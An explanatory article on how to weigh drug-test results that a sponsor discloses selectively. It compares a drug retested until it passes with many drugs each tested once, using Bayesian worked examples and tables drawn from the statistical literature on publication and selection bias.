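# Judging selectively disclosed test results: one drug retested until it passes versus many drugs tested once

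## The evaluator's problem: seeing only the tests that passed

When an organisation tests its own product and chooses which results to disclose, other people have to judge the product from a selected record. Drug trials are the standard example. A company pays for trials of a drug it hopes to sell, and the doctors and officials who later read about the drug may see only the trials that went well. They then face the statistical question of how much a good result should persuade them when they know or suspect that there were other results. Much of the work on this question is Bayesian, meaning that it treats a probability as a degree of belief that evidence can raise or lower.

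The sponsor runs the tests, wants the drug approved and chooses which results to show. The evaluator sees only those results and must decide, for example, whether to license or prescribe the drug. A drug passes a test if its result meets a threshold that both parties accept. Useless drugs sometimes pass, and working drugs sometimes fail.

Mandel and Rinott (2009), in *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints*, consider a drug company that publishes an experiment only if it produced few failures. They ask whether the company and the public should draw the same conclusion from the published data, and whether the company should disclose every experiment it ran. They caution that the example is not meant to describe the real industry. The model here is also a simplification, because it assumes that a drug either works or doesn't, while real drugs often work a little,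 or only in some patients.

### What one honestly reported test is worth

Suppose that 10% of the drugs that reach testing work. A working drug passes a test 80% of the time, and a useless one passes 5% of the time by luck. The evaluator hears about one drug, which was tested once and passed. The sponsor had promised to report the result either way. The evaluator must estimate the chance that the drug works.

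The pharmacologist David Colquhoun uses these same numbers in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014). He imagines 1,000 tests, each of a candidate drug, and counts the outcomes.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drugs | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Useless drugs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All drugs | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 passes, 80 (64%) belong to working drugs and 45 (36%) are flukes. The 5% in the set-up is the chance that a useless drug passes. People easily mistake it for the chance that a drug which passed is useless, which is 36% here because useless drugs outnumber working ones nine to one.

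Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief in light of new evidence, gives the same answer without the table. The prior is the probability that the evaluator gives to the claim before seeing the evidence, here 10%. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence under a given assumption, here 80% for a pass if the drug works and 5% if it does not. The posterior is the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence, here 64%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) defines the terms in much the same way. In a real trial, the prior and posterior are usually distributions over the possible sizes of the drug's effect rather than single percentages.

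Most of the reasoning about hidden tests is easier with one more quantity. The likelihood ratio says how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a pass it is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16. To use it, turn the prior into odds and multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 16 gives odds of 16 to 9, which is a probability of 16 / (16 + 9) = 64%.

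The ratio separates what the test contributed from what the evaluator already believed, which is useful because people disagree far more about the prior belief. A pass would raise the probability that a drug works from 50% to 94% if half of all candidates worked, and from 1% to about 14% if only 1% did. A published reply, *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, objected that the figure of 36% flukes depends on assuming that scientists guess right only one time in ten. If they guess right at least 55% of the time, the share of flukes falls to 5% or below. That is correct, but the ratio is still 16, so an evaluator who thinks sponsors choose their candidates well should use the same ratio with a higher prior.

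The ratio of 16 depends on the quality of the test. Statisticians call the chance that a working drug passes the test's power, and Colquhoun notes that values around 50% are common in published work. At 50% power, the ratio drops to 10 and the posterior to 53%. Drug trials tend to be better. According to the FDA, a conventional trial has 80% or 90% power, and the limit on false passes is almost always 2.5%, counting only flukes in the drug's favour. With 80% power and a 2.5% limit, the ratio would be 32 and the posterior 78%. The rounder figures of 80% and 5% are good enough for an example.

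A failed test is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.95, or about 0.21, which lowers the probability that the drug works from 10% to 2.3% (20 of the 875 drugs that fail are working drugs). A sponsor who withholds a failure therefore withholds a result that would have lowered the evaluator's estimate considerably.

### What changes when the sponsor chooses

Colquhoun deliberately confines the calculation to an ideal case, with proper randomisation and a single outcome fixed in advance. The evaluator's problem starts when somebody has picked the result out of a larger set. Such a result is often called filtered evidence. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. By law, the arguer must say only true things but may leave things out. Each statement is good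 evidence on its own, yet an arguer with enough facts to choose from could apparently convince a listener of anything.

His simpler example uses a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both possibilities equally likely at the start. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. Someone flips the coin ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

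Suppose the speaker had chosen those three flips beforehand and would have reported them however they landed. The three heads then double the odds three times, to 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker instead reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and three doublings with seven halvings leave odds of 1 to 16. If the speaker would have mentioned those three flips only if all ten made a heads-favouring coin more than 98% probable, at least eight of the ten were heads. The same true report can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker decided what to report.

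A disclosure rule is the rule a sponsor uses to decide which results to show, based on what the results are. A naive evaluator ignores this rule and treats the results shown as if they were all the results. An informed evaluator takes the rule into account and calculates how likely the sponsor would be to show exactly these results if the drug works, and how likely if it does not.

The distinction follows Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities*, which separates learning that something is true from learning that somebody said it. One of its examples is an old puzzle about three prisoners, a, b and c, two of whom will die. Prisoner a thinks his chance of dying is two in three. He asks the jailer to name another prisoner who will die, and the jailer names c. A naive prisoner would rule out the case in which c lives and conclude that his own chance of dying has dropped to one half. But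 suppose a knows that this jailer avoids naming c whenever he can. Then b must be the one who lives, since otherwise the jailer would have named b, and a is certain to die.

Grünwald and Halpern also show that the naive calculation gives the right answer if the chance of hearing the report is the same in every state of the world that the report leaves open. They find that this condition holds rather rarely, but it does hold for a sponsor who tests one drug once and reports the result only if it is a pass. This sponsor is certain to report a pass whether or not the drug works, so the naive 64% is correct. The sponsor's reporting rule matters only when the sponsor is silent. An evaluator who knows that the test took place and hears nothing should conclude that the drug failed the test, and lower the probability that it works to 2.3%. An evaluator who is unsure whether there was a test can conclude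 less from the silence.

Selective disclosure does not always weaken the evidence from a disclosed pass. The effect depends on what the hidden tests measured. If each test was of a different drug, drawn independently from a population in which the evaluator knows that 10% work (the different-drugs case), a disclosed pass keeps its full likelihood ratio of 16 because, as Senn (2013) explains in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, one drug's results carry no information about another's. If all the tests were of one drug (the same-drug case), Mandel and Rinott (2007) show in *On statistical inference under selection bias* that the evaluator can no longer ignore the selection. With unlimited retesting, where the sponsor repeats the test and discards failures until one passes, the pass provides no evidence that the drug works.

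The opposite mistake is to throw out every result from an interested party. Yudkowsky warns against this because anyone can dismiss evidence they dislike by complaining that it was filtered. Throwing out such results also loses information. In the coin example, the speaker reported only heads, but a listener who knew the speaker did this could still work out all ten flips.

That listener did know the habit, though. Grünwald and Halpern concede that in practice it is often unclear which probabilities belong in the larger calculation, and that people may discover they need it only after they have heard the report. An evaluator facing a real sponsor is usually in that position, having seen a pass and having to guess the sponsor's disclosure rule.

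### What a sponsor can leave out

A sponsor can hide a whole trial. When this happens across a field, and some kinds of results are more likely to be published than others, it is called publication bias. A sponsor can also publish a trial but choose which of its results to report. Prieto, Ucci and colleagues (2026) treat these as separate problems in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*. An evaluator should too, because a reader who has counted every trial may still have missed the selection within them.

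*Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* describes two forms of selection within a trial. Trialists may measure an outcome but leave it out of the report. For example, they may count deaths in both groups but publish no figures because the comparison favoured the other treatment. They may also analyse an outcome in several ways and fully report only the most favourable version. *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials* gives a typical case of the second form, in which trialists planned to compare all patients in their randomly assigned groups but published an analysis of only those who followed the treatment protocol.

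The choice of outcome definition can determine whether a trial passes. Prieto and colleagues describe a reanalysis of one randomised trial under eight different definitions of a bleeding outcome. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as big as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. For the same patients, it ranged from below 0.001, a clear pass, to 0.89, which is no real evidence of an effect. The reanalysis did not show that the original trialists had picked their definition for its result.

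It is harder to establish how often people pick which results to report. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 147 properly registered trials, in which 46 (31%) published a different main outcome from the one they had registered. They note that a discrepancy does not by itself prove bias, because trialists sometimes change an outcome for good reasons and say so. The direction of the changes is stronger evidence. In the 23 cases where the study could assess it, 19 favoured a statistically significant result. The sample is small, but honest corrections should not favour significant results so heavily.

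Choosing among several analyses of one trial affects the evaluator's calculation in nearly the same way as retesting one drug, because every analysis, reported or not, concerns the same drug. But the analyses also use the same patients, so their results tend to rise and fall together. Eight analyses are therefore less likely than eight new trials to give a useless drug a lucky pass. They are still more likely to do so than a single analysis, so the 5% in the example is too low.

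Like Yudkowsky's arguer, the sponsor here may leave results out but may not invent them, so every pass shown is a real test that met the threshold. If the sponsor could forge data, the evaluator could not apply the 80% and the 5% to the reported results and would have to check for fraud before doing any statistics.

### Who is in the evaluator's position

Regulators are the obvious example, and the FDA guidance shows that the agency is preparing to use explicitly Bayesian reasoning. It allows a sponsor to define success as exceeding an agreed posterior probability that the drug's benefit is above some minimum. If the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial, a 98% posterior probability that a drug is effective means a 2% probability that it is not, and officials can ask whether 2% is small enough for the disease in question.

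A regulator can require a sponsor to hand over results, but doctors choosing a prescription and panels writing treatment guidelines mostly have to rely on what journals publish. Many of them use systematic reviews, which gather the trials of a treatment and combine their results. *Determinants of selective reporting* lists policy makers and ordinary citizens among those who also depend on such reviews. A review can only combine the results that reviewers can find. If sponsors held back failures, the combined estimate will look more precise than any single trial's and may still be too favourable.

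Selection can also bias the prior. The FDA asks sponsors who build a prior from earlier studies to document the steps they took to avoid favouring the studies with the best results. The 10% in the running example could be biased in the same way. An evaluator who estimated the share of working drugs from published trials alone would probably get a higher figure, and would then use too high a prior for every new drug, including those whose sponsors had reported everything.

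## Finding out whether the hidden tests were of the same drug

An evaluator who has seen one pass and suspects there were also failures needs to know whether the sponsor responded to a failure by moving on to another drug or by testing the same one again. The pass is genuine either way, but in the running example the drug has a 64% chance of working if the sponsor moved on after each failure, and only a 10% chance if it retested the same drug until it passed.

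### Counting the passes

As before, 10% of drugs work, working drugs pass 80% of their tests and useless ones pass 5%. Suppose a sponsor tests many unrelated drugs once each, hides the failures and shows a pass. Hiding the failures does not change the share of passes that come from working drugs, so the drug behind the shown pass still has a 64% chance of working, however many drugs the sponsor tested.

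Now suppose a sponsor has one drug and money for five tests, stops at the first pass, and shows only that test. A working drug would fail all five tests only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). A useless drug would fail all five 77.4% of the time (0.95⁵), so it has a 22.6% chance of passing once. If 1,000 drugs went through this procedure, nearly all of the 100 working ones and about 204 of the 900 useless ones would have a pass to show. The chance that a drug with a shown pass works is then 100 / 304, or 33%.

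The table below gives the results of the same calculation for other limits. The last column is for a sponsor who runs the same number of tests, each on a different drug.

| Most tests the sponsor will run | Working drugs with a pass to show (of 100) | Useless drugs with a pass to show (of 900) | Likelihood ratio | Chance the drug works, same drug retested | Chance the drug works, different drugs |
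|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 45 | 16 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 96 | 88 | 9.8 | 52% | 64% |
| 5 | 100 | 204 | 4.4 | 33% | 64% |
| 10 | 100 | 361 | 2.5 | 22% | 64% |
| 20 | 100 | 577 | 1.6 | 15% | 64% |
| No limit | 100 | 900 | 1 | 10% | 64% |

The first few retests weaken the evidence from a reported pass the most. A working drug usually passes its first test, so nearly all the retests give useless drugs another chance to pass. If there is no limit on retests, every drug eventually passes, and a reported pass leaves the evaluator's probability that the drug works at its prior value.

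The 33% for five tests is an average over sponsors with very different histories. If the evaluator learned that the drug had passed at the first attempt, the chance that it works would be 64%. If it had failed four times and then passed, the evaluator would multiply the ratio of 16 by four ratios of 0.21, and the chance would be about 0.35%. Retesting is a problem only when failures are hidden, because an evaluator who sees every result can multiply in the ratio for each one.

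Kristensen and Parner (2025), in *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation of an adaptive design*, describe a version of this within a single trial. The investigators run the trial to its planned end, find the point at which the average response so far was highest, and discard the results of every patient after it. They then report the trial as if they had stopped there. The discarded results correspond to the hidden failures, and they come from patients who took the same drug.

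### The general formula

Real results are more detailed than pass or fail, and real drugs differ in how well they work. To allow for this, we use θ (theta) for the unknown quantity, such as the size of the drug's effect, x for the result the sponsor shows, and f(x|θ) for the likelihood of that result in a single test. The selection probability s(θ) is the chance, given θ, that one test produces a result the sponsor would show. In the running example, it is 0.80 for a working drug and 0.05 for a useless one.

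Suppose the sponsor keeps testing one drug until it has something to show. The result x may turn up on the first test, with probability f(x|θ). It may turn up on the second test after one hidden failure, with probability (1 − s(θ)) × f(x|θ), or on the third after two, and so on. These terms add up to f(x|θ) / s(θ), so

same-drug posterior ∝ prior × f(x|θ) / s(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to": the evaluator works out the right-hand side for each value of θ and then scales the answers so that they add up to 100%.

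The factor 1/s(θ) is also the average number of tests the sponsor needs to get a pass. A working drug needs 1.25 and a useless one needs 20, which is 16 times as many. The useless drug's extra attempts exactly offset the likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of the working one. If the sponsor gives up after N tests, the sum has only N terms and the factor becomes (1 − (1 − s(θ))ᴺ) / s(θ), which gives the rows of the table.

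When the sponsor takes a new drug after each failure, the hidden tests say nothing about the drug that it finally shows. The chance of a hidden failure is now the failure rate of the whole pool. Write S for the pool's average selection probability, here 0.125. The chance that the sponsor ends up showing a drug of quality θ with result x is prior × f(x|θ) / S. Since S is the same for every θ, it drops out in the scaling:

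different-drugs posterior ∝ prior × f(x|θ)

This is the ordinary calculation with no correction, even though the shown results were selected for being good. Selection makes good results more common among the shown tests, so the likelihood has to be divided by s(θ). It also makes good drugs more common among the shown drugs, which multiplies the prior by s(θ), and the two factors cancel.

In the running example, 10% of the drugs in the pool work, but 64% of those with a shown pass do, because working drugs pass more often. The evaluator could start from 64%, and the shown result would then add nothing, since the sponsor was always going to show a pass. The result also adds nothing when one drug can be retested without limit, but the evaluator stays at 10%, because retesting cannot turn a useless drug into a working one.

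The economists Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, state both results as one lemma about journals. If the parameters are "unrelated", each study measures its own quantity, drawn from a known distribution, and the reader can ignore the journal's selection. If they are "common", all the studies measure one quantity, and the reader must divide by the selection probability. In one sentence of the earlier draft, Andrews and Kasy (2017), the two names are swapped, so the absence of any selection effect appears under common parameters. The published supplement has "unrelated" there, which agrees with the algebra in both versions.

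Their lemma also covers disclosure rules under which some failures become public. Suppose a sponsor retests one drug until some result becomes public, and a failure becomes public one time in ten. The selection probability is then 0.80 + 0.02 = 0.82 for a working drug and 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 for a useless one. Dividing each pass rate by its selection probability gives a likelihood ratio of 2.8, so a drug with a disclosed pass has a 24% chance of working. That is still low, but higher than 10%, because the evaluator now learns something from not having seen a failure.

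The idea that Bayesians can ignore selection goes back to the statistician Philip Dawid. He argued in 1994 that a posterior already accounts for the data, so it cannot matter whether someone chose the question before or after seeing them. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this with simulated drugs. In each of 1,000 runs, he drew ten true effects from a known population and added measurement noise with four times the variance of the effects. In half the runs he picked one drug at random, and in the other half he picked the drug with the highest measured effect. In theory, the best estimate of the true effect is 0.2 times the measured one. The simulation gave 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher measurements, but a given measurement implied about the same true effect, on average, in both groups.

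Senn's explanation is that anyone who knows the population has already compared the drug with every other drug that might have come from it. The nine losing drugs are only a small sample of those. Kristensen and Parner, summarizing the later work, say Bayesian inference appears immune to selection because the priors treat the unknown quantities as independent. When one drug is retested many times, those quantities are all the same drug's effect, so they are completely dependent.

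### One adverse reaction in twenty patients

Mandel and Rinott work out in full a safety example that makes the difference easier to see. Each experiment gives a drug to 20 patients and counts adverse reactions. The evaluator hears about an experiment only if it had at most one reaction, and does not know how many other experiments there were. The true reaction rate is unknown and has a uniform prior, so every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before any data.

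In Model I, all the experiments share one reaction rate. In Model II, each has its own rate, drawn independently from the prior. The table gives the range that contains the true rate with 95% probability, leaving 2.5% on each side. The averages come from the same formulas.

| Reactions shown | Different rates (Model II) | Average | One shared rate (Model I) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0.001 to 0.161 | 0.05 | 0.003 to 0.698 | 0.18 |
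| 1 of 20 | 0.012 to 0.238 | 0.09 | 0.062 to 0.978 | 0.54 |

If the tests were of different drugs, the evaluator can take a report of one reaction in 20 patients roughly at face value and estimate a reaction rate of about 9%, very probably below 24%. If one drug was tested repeatedly, the same report leaves almost every rate possible. The evaluator has then learned almost nothing, since the prior's 95% range was already 2.5% to 97.5%.

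The average even rises a little, from 0.50 to 0.54, after a report that looks reassuring, because the sponsor was always going to show either no reactions or one, and one is the worse result. Mandel and Rinott prove that this happens with any prior, and that the posterior after a single reaction gets closer to the prior as the experiment gets larger. In a huge experiment, a drug with any appreciable reaction rate will hardly ever produce no reactions, so if the sponsor waits for a result of none or one, it will almost certainly be one. An evaluator therefore learns less from the report when the trial is larger, and should not take comfort from the trial's size.

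Model I is an extreme assumption, though. Retesting does less damage when a bad drug is less likely to produce the result shown. If the true rate were 50%, an experiment with 20 patients would produce at most one reaction about once in 50,000 tries, and no sponsor runs that many trials. If a sponsor stops after ten tests, the formula for a limited number of tests gives a range of roughly 0.02 to 0.29 for one reaction, which is much closer to the answer for different drugs. Retesting undermines the pass in the running example more, because a useless drug passes one time in 20 and a large company could run 20 tests.

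### Why frequentists correct in both cases

A frequentist treats the reaction rate as a fixed unknown number and judges a method by how often it would be right over many uses. A 95% confidence interval has to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the true rates are. This calculation has no prior for selection to tilt, so nothing cancels the division by s(θ).

Mandel and Rinott imagine a scientist who consults a statistician only about experiments with zero or one reaction. For one reaction in 20 patients, a standard interval that ignores this selection runs from 0.0013 to 0.2487. The statistician's corrected interval runs from 0.0026 to 1 under either model. Such caution can be justified even when the drugs are different. If every drug the scientist tests has a reaction rate above 25%, all the standard intervals the statistician reports will be wrong, because none of them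 reaches 25%.

A Bayesian with the uniform prior answers that the drugs came from a different pool, in which a quarter of the drugs have rates below 25% and supply about 99% of the results shown. The frequentist does not rely on knowledge of the pool and so, unlike the Bayesian, is protected if that knowledge is mistaken.

The scientist's complaint is different because she also counts the experiments she never brought to the statistician. If all the rates are above 25%, experiments with at most one reaction make up less than 2.5% of the total. Her standard intervals are right often enough across all her experiments. Mandel and Rinott conclude that the scientist and the statistician have conflicting goals, and that frequentist theory cannot determine whose to pursue. In drug approval, the evaluator is in the statistician's position, since the evaluator sees only the selected results.

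The frequentist correction leaves nothing to analyse when the sponsor reports a pass and no other details. Because the sponsor shows only passes, any result the evaluator sees was certain to be a pass, whether or not the drug works. An evaluator who wants to use this method has to ask for the size of the effect, or at least the p-value. A result far beyond the threshold can still be informative, because a useless drug that passes by luck will rarely exceed it by much.

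### Telling the two cases apart

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) comes from Meta, which tests changes to online products. According to the paper, the company doesn't need to adjust for selection if it tests many different changes and wants to know the effects of those it launched. It does need to adjust if it tests one change to a recommender system several times and looks only at the tests that met the launch criteria. The company can look up which of these it did, but an outside evaluator often can't.

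The distinction is also harder to apply than it looks. Yekutieli (2018) illustrates it with students in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*. Ability in the school population follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A student's score is ability plus noise with the same variance, and students who score above 0 go to college. A college professor meets a student who scored 1. The best estimate of the student's ability is 0.5, halfway between the score and the population mean, and the professor doesn't need to correct for everyone in the class having been admitted.

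A high-school teacher may make predictions only for students who can be admitted. Yekutieli calculates that the teacher should predict 0.10 for a student who scored 1, though integrating the formula numerically gives 0.09. The estimate drops because the teacher divides by the chance of scoring above 0. That chance is small for weak students, so dividing by it gives them more weight. The chance increases with ability, as the lower estimate requires, though Yekutieli's text says it decreases.

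Yekutieli calls ability a "random" parameter for the professor, meaning that selection acts on student and score together. For the teacher it is "fixed", meaning that the student stays the same and selection acts only on the score. But ability does not become fixed just because the teacher comments only on some scores. If every student sits one exam and the teacher says nothing about those who scored below 0, the teacher discusses the same students the professor will meet, and 0.5 is right for both. The lower figure is right if each student resits until the score is above 0. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, describe the fixed case this way, with new data drawn for the same parameter until one result is selected.

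The same point clears up a disagreement about Senn's drugs. Yekutieli argues that real compounds are distinct unknown constants, so an analyst should usually treat their effects as fixed and correct for selection. For two compounds with measured effects of 0 and 2, and noise as in Senn's simulation, this correction lowers the estimate for the better one from 0.4 to 0.164. But the correct estimate seems to depend on the laboratory's procedure rather than on whether compounds are constants. It is 0.4 if the laboratory ran the comparison once and would have reported whichever compound won, and 0.164 if the laboratory would have repeated the comparison until this particular compound won.

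An evaluator learns most by finding out what the sponsor would have tested next if the shown test had failed. If the sponsor would have moved on to an unrelated drug, the pass is as strong as evidence as it would be if it were the only test. If the sponsor would have retested the same drug, the table of retests applies. If the sponsor had said in advance that there would be only one test, the pass needs no correction. A sponsor may also do both, giving each drug on a long list up to five tests before moving to the next. A shown pass from that sponsor means a 33% chance that the drug works, because the evaluator can ignore the other drugs but not the hidden tests of this one.

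"Same drug" here means "same unknown quantity". In Mandel and Rinott's account, the experiments with different reaction rates test one new drug at different doses. Trials of one drug in different diseases may also measure different quantities, but these are unlikely to be independent, and related quantities need a separate analysis.

Rasines and Young doubt that anyone can always tell whether the hidden tests were of the same drug. They accept both formulas, but note that the process that led to a parameter being studied may not be well defined, and they suggest using the corrected posterior to be safe. They also worry about how the uncorrected posterior behaves for particular drugs. In their simulation, its 90% intervals cover the true effect far too rarely when that effect is low and the analyst sees only positive results. They concede that a purist could reply that the intervals still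 have the right coverage on average over the prior.

In the running example, their advice to correct for unlimited retesting lowers the probability that a drug with a shown pass works from 64% to 10%, which amounts to ignoring the pass. If the sponsor had really tested many different drugs once each, an evaluator who did this would reject good drugs along with the flukes. The advice makes more sense as a default when retesting is cheap and the sponsor will not say what it did. If the evaluator can put even a rough limit on the number of retests, the formula with that limit is better than either extreme.

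### What the different-drugs result requires

Even when the hidden tests were of other drugs, the 64% holds only if the prior fits the pool from which the sponsor took its drugs. The fit matters more than usual because only the prior corrects for selection. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 true effects, measured each once, and selected the 932 that stood out. With the prior that had generated the effects, 95% intervals contained the true value for 888 of the 932, or 95.3%. With a vague prior that treated all effects as equally likely, they contained it for only 610, or 65%.

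Mudd and colleagues found signs of the same dependence in real data from 167 experiments that Meta had repeated. Estimates that used a prior for the whole pool had an average error 12% lower than the raw measurements. A method that allowed for a badly fitting prior cut the error by 21%.

The prior should be the share of working drugs among all drugs tested, not just those shown. Suppose an evaluator finds that 64% of the drugs shown to have passed in the past worked, and uses that as the prior for the next one. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of 16 again gives 97%, but this counts the pass twice, since the 64% already includes the effect of passing.

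The draws also have to be independent. In the running example, the evaluator must already know that 10% of the pool works, and one drug's failure must not change the chance that the next one works. If the drugs share a chemical structure, or if the evaluator is unsure how good the pool is, the hidden failures become relevant again.

The sponsor's choice of what to disclose must depend only on the test results. Andrews and Kasy's proof assumes that, once the result is known, whether it was published gives the reader no further information about the true effect. A sponsor with private knowledge can violate this assumption. Suppose a company can tell by some other means which of its drugs work. It discloses every pass by a useless drug but only half the passes by working drugs, keeping the rest secret while it negotiates a sale. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 8 and the posterior to 47%,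 even though every test was of a different drug. Private knowledge could also raise both figures, if the company used it to withhold passes by useless drugs.

Kristensen and Parner raise a similar concern about trials that can stop early. The usual Bayesian analysis ignores the stopping threshold, but they show that it needs a correction if the threshold is related to the drug's true effect across the trials the evaluator has in mind. The two might be related if investigators set thresholds according to what they expected of the drug. A threshold for disclosing results could raise the same problem.

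Finally, the evaluator has to be asking about the drug the sponsor showed. Suppose the sponsor tested 20 different drugs, one passed, and the evaluator knows this. The shown drug has a 64% chance of working whatever happened to the other 19. But an investor deciding what the company is worth wants to know how many of the 20 work. Each of the 19 drugs that failed has a 2.3% chance of working, so the expected number of working drugs is about 1.1. An investor who saw the pass but thought the other drugs were untested would give each of them the original 10% chance and expect about 2.5 to work.

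## Drugs that are related, or drawn from a pool of unknown quality

An evaluator who ignores hidden tests of other drugs assumes that the quality of the pool is known and that the drugs are independent. For many sponsors, neither assumption is safe. A new company has no track record from which to judge its pool. Chemists often develop several compounds with the same basic structure, and these tend to succeed or fail together. A company may also test one compound at several doses. In each case, the evaluator could have learned something about the shown drug from the hidden failures, though less than from failures of that same drug.

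### A pool that may be rich or poor

Suppose a new company draws its drugs from a pool that is equally likely to be rich or poor. In a rich pool 30% of the drugs work, and in a poor pool 1% do. As before, working drugs pass 80% of the time and useless ones 5%. The company tests a different drug each time, stops at the first pass and shows only that test.

| | Rich pool | Poor pool |
|---|---|---|
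| Drugs that work | 30% | 1% |
| Chance that a drug passes its test | 27.5% | 5.75% |
| Chance that a drug which passed works | 87% | 14% |

The naive evaluator averages 30% and 1% to get a prior of 15.5%, multiplies the odds by 16 and arrives at 75%. A single test is 4.8 times as likely to produce a pass if the pool is rich (27.5% versus 5.75%), so an evaluator who treats the pass as the only test implicitly raises the chance of a rich pool from 50% to 83%. The 75% is a weighted average of 87% for a rich pool, with a weight of 83%, and 14% for a poor one, with a weight of 17%.

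The informed evaluator knows that the company would eventually have found a pass with either pool. The company would have needed about 4 tests on average if the pool was rich and 17 if it was poor, but the evaluator can't see how many tests it ran. The chance of a rich pool therefore stays at 50%, and the chance that the shown drug works is halfway between 87% (rich pool) and 14% (poor pool), or 51%.

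Testing drugs from one pool until something passes raises the same problem as retesting one drug until it passes, even though the company tested each drug only once. Each test is 4.8 times as likely to produce a pass with a rich pool as with a poor one, but the extra attempts a poor pool needs exactly cancel that ratio. Within either pool, a working drug is still 16 times as likely to pass as a useless one, so the pass raises the probability that the drug works from 15.5% to 51%.

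Yekutieli gives a general formula for this situation, in which he calls the drug's effect a "mixed" parameter. Write S for the chance that a drug from a given pool passes. Then

posterior ∝ f(x|θ) × the sum, over the possible pools, of P(pool) × P(θ|pool) / S

The evaluator divides by the pool's selection probability, whereas the same-drug formula divides by the drug's. The right-hand side is 0.80 × (0.5 × 0.30 / 0.275 + 0.5 × 0.01 / 0.0575) = 0.506 for a working drug and 0.494 for a useless one.

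The lemma in Andrews and Kasy covers only the two extremes, a pool that the reader knows exactly and a pool in which every study measures the same quantity. They point out that the difference doesn't matter to a reader who sees one unselected result. This is also true of the rich-or-poor pool. If the company had tested one drug and promised to report the result either way, 75% would be correct, and the evaluator would need only the overall prior of 15.5%.

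A limited budget helps the evaluator somewhat, since a poor pool may then produce no pass. The chance that a shown drug works is 64% if the company can afford to test at most ten drugs, and 57% if it can afford to test at most twenty.

Seeing the failures helps much more. Each failed drug multiplies the odds of a rich pool by 0.77, because 72.5% of drugs fail in a rich pool and 94.25% fail in a poor one.

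| Other drugs that failed before the pass | Chance that the pool is rich | Chance that the shown drug works |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 75% |
| 4 | 63% | 60% |
| 9 | 31% | 37% |
| 19 | 3% | 16% |
| Unknown number, no limit | 50% | 51% |

If the evaluator knew the quality of the pool, they could ignore the failures of other drugs. Here the quality is unknown, so 19 such failures reduce the chance that the shown drug works from 75% to 16%.

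Doses of one compound can be treated like drugs drawn from one pool. Mandel and Rinott use doses as their example of experiments with different reaction rates, but they have to assume that the rates are independent draws to get an answer. Real doses of one drug share its chemistry. Suppose that one compound in five is active, that an active compound works at half the doses a company might try, independently from dose to dose, and that an inactive compound works at none. A dose then has a 10% chance of working, as in the running example. If the company tries up to five doses, tests each once and shows the first pass, the shown dose has a 48% chance of working. That is between the 33% for up to five tests of one drug and the 64% for unrelated drugs. Neighbouring doses are probably more alike than this example assumes, which would move the figure towards 33%.

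### Dawid's argument and Senn's reply

The table of failures is relevant to an old dispute about whether a Bayesian ever needs to correct for selection. In 1994 Dawid considered a trial in which researchers grow many varieties of a crop, pick the one with the highest yield and then estimate its true yield. A frequentist lowers the estimate because the winner was probably lucky. Dawid argued that a Bayesian doesn't need to, because anyone who has all the yields can already see which is highest.

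Dawid thought the logic was sound but found the conclusion hard to accept, a conflict known as Dawid's selection paradox. He blamed the convenient priors that statisticians usually choose, which he said have "an unreasonable determinism property". An analyst who gives every variety the same fixed bell curve as a prior is claiming to know the whole population of varieties in advance.

Senn shows how strong that claim is by drawing true effects at random from a bell curve and checking how well each sample reproduces the curve. Samples of 10 and 100 did so badly, and even 1,000 gave only a fair fit. An analyst who adopts such a prior therefore claims to know as much as someone who has already seen thousands of treatments, each measured almost perfectly.

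In his 2008 paper, Senn replaces this prior with a hierarchical model, in which the quality of the pool is itself unknown. The pool is a class of similar compounds. The average effect of the class comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 − γ², and each compound's effect varies around that average with variance γ². The total variance is always 1, so γ² only sets how alike the compounds are. They are unrelated when γ² = 1, which is the different-drugs case, and all have the same effect when γ² = 0, which is the same-drug case.

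Senn then works an example. One compound has a measured effect of 3, the others in its class average 1, and the measurement noise has variance 0.5. If the analyst ignored the other compounds, the best estimate for the first one would be 2. Senn's formula gives these estimates when the analyst takes them into account:

| γ² | 1 other compound | 4 others | 99 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical effects) | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
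| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 (unrelated) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The other compounds affect the estimate in two ways. Their average of 1 is above the 0 that the analyst expected, so the class is probably good, which raises the estimate. They also make the analyst more certain of the class average, so more of the gap between 3 and 1 is probably luck, which lowers the estimate. The lowering effect is stronger when the compounds are much alike, and the raising effect is stronger when they differ a lot. With these numbers, the two effects balance at γ² = 0.5.

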